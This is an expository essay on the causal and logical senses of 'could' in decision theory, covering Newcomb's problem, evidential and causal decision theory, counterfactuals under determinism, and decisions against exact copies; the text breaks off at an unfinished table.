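# Causal and Logical Senses of "Could" in Decision Theory, and What an Optimal Choice Shows

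## Newcomb's problem and the two standard ways to evaluate a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Its basic attitude is preference, which compares options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, preferring option A to option B means, roughly, taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. Anyone who calls a choice the best one therefore has some view about what the alternatives were and how each would have turned out. People usually share that view and don't need to state it, but they disagree about it in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. Even people who agree on every stated fact of the case disagree about which choice is best.

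A journey to work illustrates the terms needed to make the comparison exact. At ten past eight, a traveller stands outside a station.

- The **option set** contains the alternatives with which we compare a choice. Hers contains the train, the bus and a taxi.
- The **outcome function** is the rule that gives what would result from each member of the option set: by train she arrives at ten to nine, by bus at a quarter past, by taxi a little earlier than the train and a good deal poorer.
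- A **decision point** is one moment of choice, with what the agent then knows and the actions then open to her. Here it is ten past eight, with the departure board in view and no news of the traffic.
- A **policy** assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation she might make. "Train if the board shows it on time, otherwise the bus" is a policy, and she could adopt it the night before.

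An agent's options are harder to define than they seem. David Lewis, who helped develop causal decision theory, defined them in 1981 as a set of mutually exclusive propositions, any of which she can make true at will, though she cannot make anything more specific true at will. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *What are our options?* that this definition fails. Since Caesar crossed the Rubicon, someone who raises a hand at will also makes true at will the more specific proposition that the hand is up and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. A workable definition has to exclude facts outside the agent's control from the description of her options. In Newcomb's problem, the options are therefore "take one box" and "take both", and the contents of the boxes are part of the outcomes.

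### The problem and its origin

An agent stands before two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps the contents of whatever she takes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all of this except what the forecast was, and nothing she does now changes the contents. She cares only about getting as much money as possible.

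| | Forecast: one box (opaque box full) | Forecast: both boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent chooses after the predictor has acted. She observes nothing that indicates which column she is in, so a policy in this problem is a choice of row, or a probability for each row.

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and Martin Gardner's July 1973 column in *Scientific American* introduced it to general readers, many of whom wrote letters in response. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), also by Gardner, includes Nozick's comments on the letters. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating,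 and the other 17 rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. Nozick also stated a rule that shorter accounts often omit. The predictor puts no money in the opaque box if it expects the agent to leave her choice to some random event, so she cannot avoid the problem by tossing a coin.

Other details vary between tellings. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), point out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original and that he spoke only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor; later versions added the percentages.

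### Two arguments

The argument for taking both boxes compares the payoffs in each column of the table. If the opaque box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better either way, so it *dominates* one-boxing, and the agent needs no probabilities to see this. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both, so the agent knows her advice before hearing it. Many of the letter-writers mistook dominance reasoning for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick corrected them, explaining that someone who reasons this way fully expects to end up with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes.

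The argument for taking one box relies on the predictor's record. An agent who takes both boxes can be almost sure that the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty, while one who takes only the opaque box can be almost sure of getting the million. So an agent should weight each payoff by its probability given the choice she is considering. For a predictor who is right nine times in ten, Schmidtz and Wright calculate an expected payoff of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

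Dominance reasoning is known to be unreliable when the choice affects how likely each state is. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun without studying, and that she should therefore not study. She overlooks that studying makes her more likely to pass. Schwarz gives her a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and 20 per cent if she does not. With his utilities for the four outcomes, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6, even though not studying is better whether she passes or fails.

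One might suspect the same mistake in Newcomb's problem, especially if the columns are relabeled "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. The four payoffs are the same as before, but neither row now dominates.

The table we use must have columns that are independent of the agent's action, but "independent" can mean two things. A state is *probabilistically* independent of an action if learning that the agent took it would leave one's confidence in the state unchanged. It is *causally* independent if the action has no influence on it. "The opaque box is full" is causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent, because the choice is strong evidence about the contents. "The predictor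 is right" can be probabilistically independent, if the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of chooser. It is not causally independent, because once the forecast exists, the agent's choice settles whether it was correct. Schwarz traces the split between the two standard theories to this distinction. Evidential decision theory requires probabilistic independence, and causal decision theory requires causal independence.

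### The two formulas

Both theories can also use the original table if the column probabilities are allowed to vary with the action. Here u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and we assume that utility is proportional to money.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** is the rule to choose the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. It ranks actions by

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

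where the sum runs over the states and P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A, that is, P(S and A) divided by P(A).

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the rule to choose the action whose causal consequences are best in expectation. It ranks actions by

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A, S)

where A > S abbreviates "if the agent were to do A, then S would obtain". If the action has no influence on S, then P(A > S) is just P(S), the agent's present confidence in S.

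According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed the second formula in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Gibbard and Harper introduced the letters V, for an action's value as news, and U, for how effectively it brings about what the agent wants.

Take EDT first. Let p be the agent's confidence that the forecast is correct, the same whichever choice she makes. Then

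V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or when p exceeds 0.5005. At 95 per cent accuracy, taking one box is worth $950,000 and taking both is worth $51,000. At exactly 50 per cent, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, because the choice gives no evidence about what is in the opaque box and the options differ only by the visible $1,000.

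So the conflict does not require a superhuman predictor. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives a general threshold that also covers a predictor who is more accurate about one kind of chooser than the other. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. One box has the higher V whenever the average of two numbers exceeds (1 + r)/2: the agent's confidence that the forecast is right given that she one-boxes, and her confidence that it is right given that she two-boxes. This can happen even if the predictor is nearly always wrong about one-boxers. Suppose the predictor recognises every two-boxer but only one in a hundred one-boxers. The average is 0.505, which is above the threshold of 0.5005, and V is $10,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. The figure 0.5005 assumes that utility is proportional to money. If an extra dollar matters less to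 someone who is already rich, r is somewhat larger than a thousandth and the threshold rises a little.

Under CDT the calculation is shorter. Let q be the agent's confidence that the opaque box is full. Her choice has no influence on the contents, so the same q goes into both lines:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy may affect q, but it doesn't affect this difference.

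Stalnaker's formula has a technical weakness, which shows up when the action is tossing a coin. There may be no fact about whether the coin would land heads if the agent tossed it, so the probabilities of the conditionals need not add up to one. Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided this problem by building the causal facts into the states. In Lewis's version, each state K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does, and the formula becomes U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K), where P(K) is the unconditional probability of K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all these versions of CDT give the same answer in Newcomb's problem.

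Each formula has attractions unrelated to how many boxes it recommends taking. EDT doesn't need the concept of cause, which some philosophers, including Bertrand Russell, wanted to remove from philosophy. Lewis granted that EDT was simple, elegant and powerful, but rejected it because he thought that in Newcomb problems it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Newcomb's problem does not need a predictor. In Lewis's 1979 paper, two prisoners sit in separate rooms. Each may take $1,000 or decline it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines. Each prisoner's four payoffs are those in the table above, with the other's decision replacing the forecast. Neither can influence the other, but if they think alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's. EDT and CDT give opposite answers even if the prisoners are, on average, only slightly more likely than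 chance to decide alike. Lewis also holds that the forecast in Newcomb's problem could come after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it.

### What the two theories disagree about

CDT and EDT are both rules for maximising expected value, applied to the same payoffs. To see where they part, consider an agent who already has a good idea of what she will do. With a 95 per cent accurate predictor, someone all but certain that she will one-box should be about 95 per cent confident that the opaque box is full. Someone all but certain that she will two-box should be about 5 per cent confident. Putting those values of q into the CDT formula gives:

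| The agent expects to | One box, by EDT | Both boxes, by EDT | One box, by CDT | Both boxes, by CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | $950,000 | $51,000 | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| take both boxes | $950,000 | $51,000 | $50,000 | $51,000 |

The theories assign exactly the same expected value to the action she expects to take, but their values for the other action differ by $900,000. The dispute over which choice is best therefore comes entirely from how likely we should take the million to be when we evaluate the action she does not expect to take.

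*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* connects this gap to two ways of supposing something, such as that Germany's wartime attempts to build nuclear weapons succeeded in 1944. If they did succeed, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using the weapons, since we know he never did. If they had succeeded, he would probably have used them. The first kind of supposition is *indicative* and the second *subjunctive*. EDT evaluates each action under an indicative supposition, and CDT under a subjunctive one that holds fixed whatever the action does not cause. Before choosing, an agent who is all but certain that she will two-box can suppose in either way that she takes only one box. If she does in fact take only one box, the predictor very likely foresaw that and the million is there. If she were to take only one box, she would very probably get nothing, because the opaque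 box is very probably empty and her choice would not fill it.

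## The causal sense: the action changes and the past stays fixed

To suppose an action subjunctively, as CDT does, we start with the world as it is at the decision point, change only the action, and let the world run forward. In the causal sense, the agent *could* do X if X results from changing the action alone, with everything the action does not cause held fixed. Repeating the procedure for each option gives an outcome function.

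We can make this precise with a toy model of physics. A state lists everything that is true at one instant, and a function called step takes each state to the next one. Let S be the state at the moment of choice. For each option X, let S(X) be a state just like S except that the agent has decided on X. Applying step repeatedly to S(X) gives the future that follows from X, and the agent's utility function ranks those futures. Nobody could carry out this calculation, but we can think of ordinary deliberation as approximating it. A conditional evaluated this way is a *physical* counterfactual, like "if there were an apple in the air here, it would fall".

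In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are part of S, so they are the same in both altered states, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. The result is similar when an agent plays the prisoners' dilemma against an exact physical copy of herself. The procedure replaces her decision but does not change the copy, so the copy does the same thing in every alternative, and taking the $1,000 is better whatever the copy does.

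People who find this verdict on the copies unacceptable often conclude that we should ask what would happen if the program both copies run returned a different result, which is a *logical* counterfactual. Even someone who wants logical counterfactuals in decision theory may want to use them alongside physical ones. A person has no access to her own source code, so she can suppose that she does A, and then that she does B, without contradicting anything she knows. She can seldom deduce what would follow from either, because she doesn't know the initial conditions even where she knows the laws. But she still knows a good deal about what her actions would bring about, and she cannot plan without that knowledge. Those who would drop physical counterfactuals from the theory of choice reply that this argument mostly appeals to intuition, and that a correct decision theory need not be any more intuitive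 than game theory.

### Closest worlds

Philosophers usually state the causal sense using Stalnaker and Lewis's account of counterfactuals. "If A were the case, O would be the case" is true if, among the possible worlds where A holds, O holds in those closest to the actual world. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out Lewis's 1979 account of what makes a world close. The closest worlds in which the agent acts differently match actual history until the action or shortly before it. They then diverge smoothly, with a small violation of the actual laws if needed, and obey those laws afterward. On this account counterfactuals do not *backtrack*, which means that if the agent had chosen differently, the earlier past would still have been the same.

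English allows both readings. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines you standing on the roof of a tall building with no safety net below. Gallow tells you that if you jumped, you would die. You answer that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would have to be a net, and you would live. Neither claim seems false. Gallow's holds fixed the absence of a net, while yours holds fixed your wish to live.

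The same ambiguity affects Newcomb's problem. Take an agent who has just two-boxed against a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, finds true readings of both "if you had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have got $1,000,000" and "if you had one-boxed, the predictor would still have expected two-boxing, and you would have got nothing". Causal decision theorists need the second reading, and they have to stipulate it because ordinary usage does not settle which one is meant.

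### Surgery on a causal graph

Judea Pearl's causal models offer another way to build the same alternative. A causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation shows how other variables determine the one on its left. A simple model of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has four variables. D is 1 if the agent was disposed to one-box when the predictor studied her and 0 if she was disposed to two-box. F is the forecast, C is 1 if the opaque box is full, and A is 1 if she takes only that box.

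- F := D
- C := F
- A := D
- Payoff := 1,000,000 × C + 1,000 × (1 − A)

For an agent with D = 0, the equations give an empty box, two-boxing and $1,000. To find what would have happened if she had one-boxed, we replace the equation for A with A = 1 and leave the other equations unchanged. On a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this cuts every arrow into the action but none out of it, which is why people call it surgery. D, F and C all remain 0, and she gets nothing. An agent with D = 1 one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. If we replace her equation for A with A = 0, the box stays full and her payoff rises to $1,001,000.

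Without surgery, we can infer from A = 1 that D = 1, and so that the box is full. EDT uses that inference, and cutting the arrow from D to A blocks it. We could also intervene at another node, such as D, and then the forecast would change too.

If we cut the arrows into the action, we can't keep the agent's whole causal past fixed as a working system. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* illustrates this with an oracle who has news from the future. Two presents lie under a tree, a toy for you and coal for your sister, and nobody has looked inside. You have a sticker to put on one of them. The oracle, who speaks truly because the future causes what she reports, announces that the present you mark will hold the toy. Suppose you mark your own. Gallow holds that for the purpose of choosing, we should imagine a choice that does not depend on its causal past. On this view, if you had marked your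 sister's present, she would still have had coal, because the sticker does not move the toy. The oracle's report depends on what comes of your choice, so she would presumably have announced coal instead. If we instead kept her announcement and its truth fixed, your sister would have had the toy.

### How much the alternative settles

The fixed past and the action may not determine a single outcome. Gallow sorts the main causal theories by how much they assume is *counterfactually determinate*, meaning the extent to which there is a fact about what each option would lead to. In the table, A is an option, O an outcome, K a hypothesis about what depends on the choice, and W a possible world.

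| Theory | What is determinate for each option | Value of option A |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker; Gibbard and Harper | which outcome would result | Σ P(A > O) × u(O) |
| Lewis; Skyrms | what the chance of each outcome would be | Σ P(K) × u(A, K) |
| Sobel; Joyce | possibly neither | Σ P<sub>A</sub>(W) × u(W) |

The formula in the top row fails when determinacy fails, as in the earlier coin toss. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "she would lose $99" and "she would lose $100" both have probability zero. The sum is then zero, the same as for refusing, so the formula permits the bet even though she is certain to lose at least $99.

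Lewis avoids this by letting each hypothesis K give, for every option, the chances that would obtain if the agent took it. James Joyce doubts that even the chances are always determinate. For example, he thinks the facts support no particular number for the chance that, if you had one more child than you ever actually have, she would become a dentist. He and Jordan Howard Sobel therefore use an *imaging* function, which takes each world the agent thinks might be actual and spreads its probability over worlds in which she does A, according to how likely each would be to come about if she did. Adding up the results gives P<sub>A</sub>. Gallow proves that the three formulas agree if we assume enough determinacy, which is why they agree in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the boxes and the choice together fix the payoff.

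"Everything the action does not cause" also needs care, because "cause" can mean either producing an event or influencing whether it happens. In a case that Gallow takes from Brian Hedden, a friend has thrown a rock that is about to break a window. If you throw yours as well, it will knock the friend's rock aside and break the window itself. Your throw would then cause the breaking, but the window breaks whatever you do, so you have no influence over whether it breaks and no reason to throw. The causal sense concerns influence, so it is slightly inaccurate to summarise CDT as choosing the act with the best effects.

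We must also decide whether to hold the results of later chance events fixed. Suppose you decline lottery ticket 17, and 17 then wins the draw. It seems right that you would have won if you had bought the ticket. But suppose the company had instead used a second, identical machine. Kment, who adapts the example from Dorothy Edgington, thinks it is wrong to say that 17 would still have won. The choice of machine helped produce the result and your purchase would not have, so we may hold the result fixed only when we imagine you buying the ticket. A procedure that simply restarted the world at the moment of choice would mistakenly redraw the lottery each time.

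Gallow shows that the mistake can cost money. A bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and the oracle has announced tails. If the agent evaluates the bet using the coin's 50 per cent chance of heads, it is worth $25, and CDT recommends a bet that she knows will lose. If she holds fixed every fact that is causally independent of her choice, including future facts, the bet is worth −$50. "The past stays fixed" is therefore shorthand for holding all of these facts fixed.

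It is less clear whether the agent's own motives should stay fixed. Schwarz (2019), in *Why would you do that?*, imagines someone who is afraid of heights and sensibly stays away from a cliff edge. Suppose she had gone there instead. If her beliefs and desires would have changed to make sense of going, she would not have been afraid, and going might look better than staying away. CDT would then advise her to go, as if going would remove her fear. If her motives would have stayed the same, some glitch in her brain would have made her go, and she would presumably turn round at once and seek medical advice. Neither scenario is the one she wants to evaluate. One proposal stipulates that the agent acts for some reason that continues to motivate her. Schwarz asks how an agent with no reason to go would then answer someone who asked why she was going. Schwarz remains a causal decision theorist and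 two-boxes, but considers how to state the theory an unsolved problem.

### If the past and the laws fix the action

If the laws of nature are deterministic, then those laws and the complete state of the world yesterday allow only one action today. Any possible world in which the agent acts otherwise has a different past or breaks an actual law. Determinism therefore rules out what we have assumed so far, that the action can vary while the past and the laws stay fixed.

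Gallow presents the difficulty as four claims that are each plausible and cannot all be true:

- If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated.
- If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- If you had chosen differently, something would have been different.
- If two things would each have been so, then whatever follows from them together would have been so.

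By the last claim, the laws and the initial conditions would both have held. Under determinism, they together entail every actual truth, including the choice you made, so nothing would have been different. Lewis rejects the claim about laws, and Cian Dorr rejects the claim about initial conditions. If we reject the third claim, every option has the same outcome, so no choice is ever irrational.

Gallow holds that an agent who cannot do otherwise can still have something to deliberate about, though some philosophers would disagree. In a case from *Decision and foreknowledge*, you may take $1 or $100, and an oracle announces that you will take the $1. You do, and when someone calls this irrational, you protest that you knew you would. Gallow replies that being known is different from being inevitable. The announcement changed neither your desires nor your beliefs about what each option would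 get you, so the $100 was still the rational choice. So an agent can know what she will do and still have something to decide. The case doesn't show how to evaluate the option she will not take when the past and the laws exclude it. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) describe growing pressure to deny either that agents who take determinism seriously face real choices, or that rational agents follow CDT.

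Arif Ahmed has produced much of that pressure by designing bets on the past and on the laws. In Kment's version of one such bet, P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws, makes it necessary that you do not raise your arm. You are certain that determinism is true and that you have no influence over the past or the laws. Raising your arm and not raising it are both bets on P.

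| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Don't raise it | win $1 | lose $10 |

If you raise your arm, P is false and you lose $1. If you don't, P is true and you win $1. You know this before you choose, and Ahmed and Kment both think it obvious that you should keep your arm down.

CDT with Lewis's closest worlds gives the opposite answer. P is about yesterday, so it keeps its truth value whichever action we suppose. Let p be your confidence in P. Then

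U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(don't raise) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising your arm is worth $9 more whatever p is, just as two-boxing was worth $1,000 more whatever the chance of a full box.

A causal decision theorist might cite that resemblance to argue that anyone who keeps her arm down is only managing the news, but the cases differ. A fallible predictor sometimes does leave $1,000,000 for a two-boxer, whereas under determinism nobody ever wins or loses the $10. The argument from a friend who has looked inside the opaque box also loses its force here. A friend who knew that P was true would recommend raising your arm while knowing that the past and the laws ruled it out.

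Gallow points out that if a bookmaker works out whether P is true by watching what you do, the payment depends on your action even if P does not. CDT would then advise you to keep your arm down. To remove this dependence, Gallow imagines an omniscient deity who pays in the afterlife. One may reasonably doubt how much weight to give intuitions about such a case. Gallow reports that some philosophers dismiss these bets for this reason, or deny that they are genuine decisions.

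One might instead let the past vary and keep the laws, as Dorr's view of counterfactuals suggests. If you raised your arm, yesterday would have been slightly different and P would be false. CDT then gets Ahmed's bet right but gets another one wrong. In Gallow's version, you are certain that the initial conditions of the universe were c. Bet *a* pays $10 if they were c and nothing otherwise. Bet *b* pays $1 if they were c and $11 otherwise. If you are going to take *a*, you will collect $10, but had you taken *b*, the initial conditions would have been different and you would have collected $11. If you are going to take *b*, you will collect $1, but had you taken *a*, the initial conditions would also have been different and you would have collected nothing. Either way *b* looks better, although you are certain that *a* pays $10 and *b* pays $1. Lewis's view faces the same problem if "the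 initial conditions were c" is replaced with "no law is ever violated".

Bets on the laws don't need exotic payoffs. Suppose you must assert either a deterministic theory L or its negation, and you want to assert something true. If L is true and you assert it, then on Lewis's account, asserting the negation would have required a violation of L, so the negation would have been true. Asserting the negation therefore does at least as well as asserting L by CDT's standard, however strong your evidence for L. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) give the example of Newtonian physics, which you should deny under CDT however confident you are in it. They blame the usual way of evaluating counterfactuals rather than CDT itself.

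### Kment's reply: keep only what the agent can be certain of

Kment thinks the error lies deeper. A fact is *unaffected* if it is not causally downstream of the decision and is distinct from the options themselves. The laws and everything about the past are unaffected. His principle, Fixity, is that if you are certain something is an unaffected fact, you must remain certain of it when you suppose that you take any given option. In Ahmed's bet, you are certain the laws imply that P is false if you raise your arm. You must stay certain of this when you suppose that you raise it, and so expect to lose $1. Lewis's closest worlds violate Fixity because they include a small miracle, which you are certain does not happen.

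Kment therefore values an option by what happens in worlds where the agent takes it and *every* unaffected fact is as it actually is. Under determinism, there are no such worlds for an option she will not take. To solve this, Kment evaluates each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts permit it. If determinism holds, those facts permit an option only if they guarantee it, so an agent who evaluates raising her arm assumes that the past led up to it.

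This makes his theory a hybrid. Let d(A) be the agent's confidence that the unaffected facts settle whether she does A, given that they permit A. Then

Value of A = d(A) × V(A, if settled) + (1 − d(A)) × U(A, if not settled)

where V is the EDT value and U the CDT value. An agent certain that her choice is settled in advance should follow EDT and one-box. One certain that it is not should two-box.

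Kment says that the intermediate cases depend on the details of the agent's beliefs, and the formula heavily favours one-boxing in them. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent accurate whether or not the facts settle the agent's choice. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they settle it and, if they do, that each option is equally likely. Then d is 1/3 for both options. If the opaque box also has a 50 per cent chance of being full when her choice is not settled, one-boxing is worth about $663,000 and two-boxing about $338,000. With everything else unchanged, two-boxing is worth more only if her confidence that the facts settle her choice falls below about 0.2 per cent. So a causal decision theorist who adopts this repair to escape Ahmed's bets will give up two-boxing unless she is nearly certain that her choice is undetermined. Kment accepts that his account requires rejecting the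 usual form of the dominance principle behind two-boxing.

Kment's theory can also recommend denying L when you are 70 per cent confident that it is true, which may be harder to accept. Suppose you must assert either L or its negation, and there are three possibilities. With probability 0.6, L is true and the past compels you to deny it. With probability 0.1, L is true and the past compels you to assert it. With probability 0.3, L is false and nothing compels you. To evaluate asserting L, you discard the first possibility, which leaves L with a probability of 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. To evaluate denying L, you discard the second, which leaves the denial with a probability of 0.3/0.9, or one third. The theory therefore recommends denying L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but anyone who thought it absurd for CDT to recommend denying a well-supported theory may reasonably doubt it.

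### Gallow's reply: keep both, but not together

Gallow accepts that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, and that the initial conditions would have been the same, but he rejects the principle that lets us combine these claims. Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, explains how the surgical method makes this possible. A counterfactual is true if some correct causal model yields it after surgery on the antecedent. One correct model has variables for your choice and for whether a miracle occurs, with no equation connecting them, so changing the choice leaves the laws intact. Another has variables for your choice and the initial conditions, again unconnected, so changing the choice leaves the initial conditions as they were. No correct model can contain all three variables, because every combination of values in a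 correct model must be possible, and unbroken laws with these initial conditions permit only one choice. The semantics therefore does not determine whether the laws and the initial conditions would *both* have been the same.

This corrects the ranking in the bets on miracles and initial conditions, where *a* now pays $10 and *b* pays $1. Ahmed's bet on P is harder to correct, because CDT ranked raising your arm $9 higher by holding the past fixed. A theory that also holds the past fixed needs something else to reverse that ranking.

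One of Schwarz's eleven objections concerns closeness. The choice and the miracle are unconnected only if the actual world is not the only closest world in which you do what you actually do, and Schwarz sees no independent reason to believe that. Another objection uses a weaker description of the laws, which fixes their general form but leaves one parameter open. On Gallow's published conditions, the surgery then implies that if you had bet that some well-known event never happened, it would never have happened. Gallow at first rejected the example. The next day he granted that a simplification in his paper had caused the problem, and he restored a requirement from earlier work to block it.

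The objection about combining bets challenges a central part of Gallow's proposal. Suppose you are confident that there are no miracles and that the initial conditions were c. On Gallow's theory, you should accept a favourable bet on each, but the theory has no recommendation for a single bet on both, because no model covers it. Gallow calls this a nice argument for the combining principle but remains undecided, since two bets can each be worth taking when a bet on their conjunction is not. For example, it can be worth betting that a coin won't land heads, or that it won't land tails, but not that it will land neither. Schwarz answers that if anyone extended the models to cover the choice, the laws and the initial conditions at once, intervening on the choice would have to produce a changed past, a broken law or a logically impossible combination. Other philosophers have already defended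 each of the three.

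## The logical sense: the output of the decision procedure changes

Lewis, Dorr, Kment and Gallow disagree about what stays fixed when we suppose that an agent chooses otherwise, but they all vary her action. Anna Salamon (2009), in *Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, points out that Pearl's method doesn't require this. Surgery on a causal graph gives the results of setting any variable, and the method doesn't specify which variable should represent the agent's choice. She describes three candidates for that variable.

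| What we set | What a "could" is | What changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| the action | one of the things the agent might do | the effects of the action |
| the agent's physical makeup | one way of arranging the machinery between her senses and her movements | her action, and anything else the machinery affects, such as the forecast of a predictor who examined it |
| the output of her algorithm | one possible result of the computation she carries out | her action, accurate forecasts of it, and the actions of anyone else who carries out the same computation |

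The "would" in every row comes from the same surgery. An agent who deliberates this way must treat the variable she varies as independent of everything that isn't downstream of it. If she varies her action, as CDT does, she must treat it as independent of the forecast, so she takes both boxes.

Varying the agent's makeup gives a different answer. In the earlier causal model of Newcomb's problem, D recorded whether the agent was disposed to one-box when the predictor studied her. If we set D to 1, the forecast, the contents of the box and the action all follow, and she gets $1,000,000; if we set D to 0, she gets $1,000. The disposition to one-box is therefore better, even though every arrow in the model is an ordinary causal one. One-boxers can keep causal reasoning if they apply it to the agent's makeup instead of her action.

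This reading, however, must specify when the machinery changes, and Pearl's method does not determine that. If the machinery changes now, after the predictor has finished, the forecast stays the same and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. One reply to Salamon's post explains that agents of this type consider a particular earlier moment and ask how they would have fared if someone had built them differently then.

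### Spohn's causal argument for one box

Wolfgang Spohn (2012) takes a similar approach in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, and he still counts himself a causal decision theorist. He objects that the usual graphs include the agent's action but omit her decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to act. The decision causes the action and may cause other things too.

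Spohn finds this easiest to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you later drink. If you decide only at noon, the scan is over and drinking would only make you ill. Since you can foresee this, it seems that you cannot sincerely form the intention. Spohn replies that the scientist asked for a decision before midnight. A decision made by then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, so the rational decision is to drink. Being decided in this sense includes refusing to reconsider, so you drink the toxin at noon.

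Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the agent's decision causes both her action and the forecast. Ellery Eells had also explained the predictor's success by a common cause, but his was an unknown factor that influences both the forecast and the decision. An agent who knows her decision then learns nothing more about that factor from her action, so she should take both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause, and this makes one-boxing rational. If we then delete the decision from the graph, the smaller graph has an arrow from the action to the earlier forecast, because the decision influenced both. Spohn explains this arrow, which looks like backward causation, as the trace of the omitted common cause.

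Three cases about smoking show the scope of Spohn's view. If smoking causes cancer, you should not smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, abstaining won't remove the gene, so you may as well smoke. But suppose the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, independently of smoking. Spohn says that a rational person would then not have the desire, and so would not smoke. He compares Newcomb's problem to this third case. His view is not simply EDT, because he recommends smoking in the gene case.

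The argument is less secure for Newcomb's problem than for the toxin puzzle. The agent seems to start deliberating only when she stands before the boxes, which is too late for her decision to influence the forecast. Spohn answers that she may discover by deliberating that she was committed to one box all along, just as most people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. An agent who first makes up her mind in front of the boxes is like someone who first thinks about the toxin at noon, and Spohn's reasoning then favours taking both boxes.

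### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Spohn's argument and the appeal to makeup both need a causal path from something in the agent to the forecast. There may be no such path when an agent plays against a copy of herself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each knows that the other is identical, and they cannot communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

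Suppose first that the agent varies her action. She holds the copy's choice fixed and gives it some probability p of being cooperation. Then

Cooperate: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

Defect: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is worth one unit more whatever p is. But if she varies the output of the computation that both agents carry out, the copy's choice changes with hers, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

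If she varies her makeup, the answer depends on whether we imagine the change before or after the copying. The copy inherits an earlier change, so she should cooperate, but a later change leaves the copy as it was, so she should defect. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about programmers. A programmer who can alter one agent's code after the copying should, by causal reasoning, make that agent defect, while one who is writing the code that both agents will run should make them cooperate.

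We can remove the dependence on history by supposing that nobody copied anything. Two builders on opposite sides of the galaxy independently produce machines that happen to carry out the same computation. Changing one machine's makeup would then not alter the other, no matter when the change was made.

| What we vary | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
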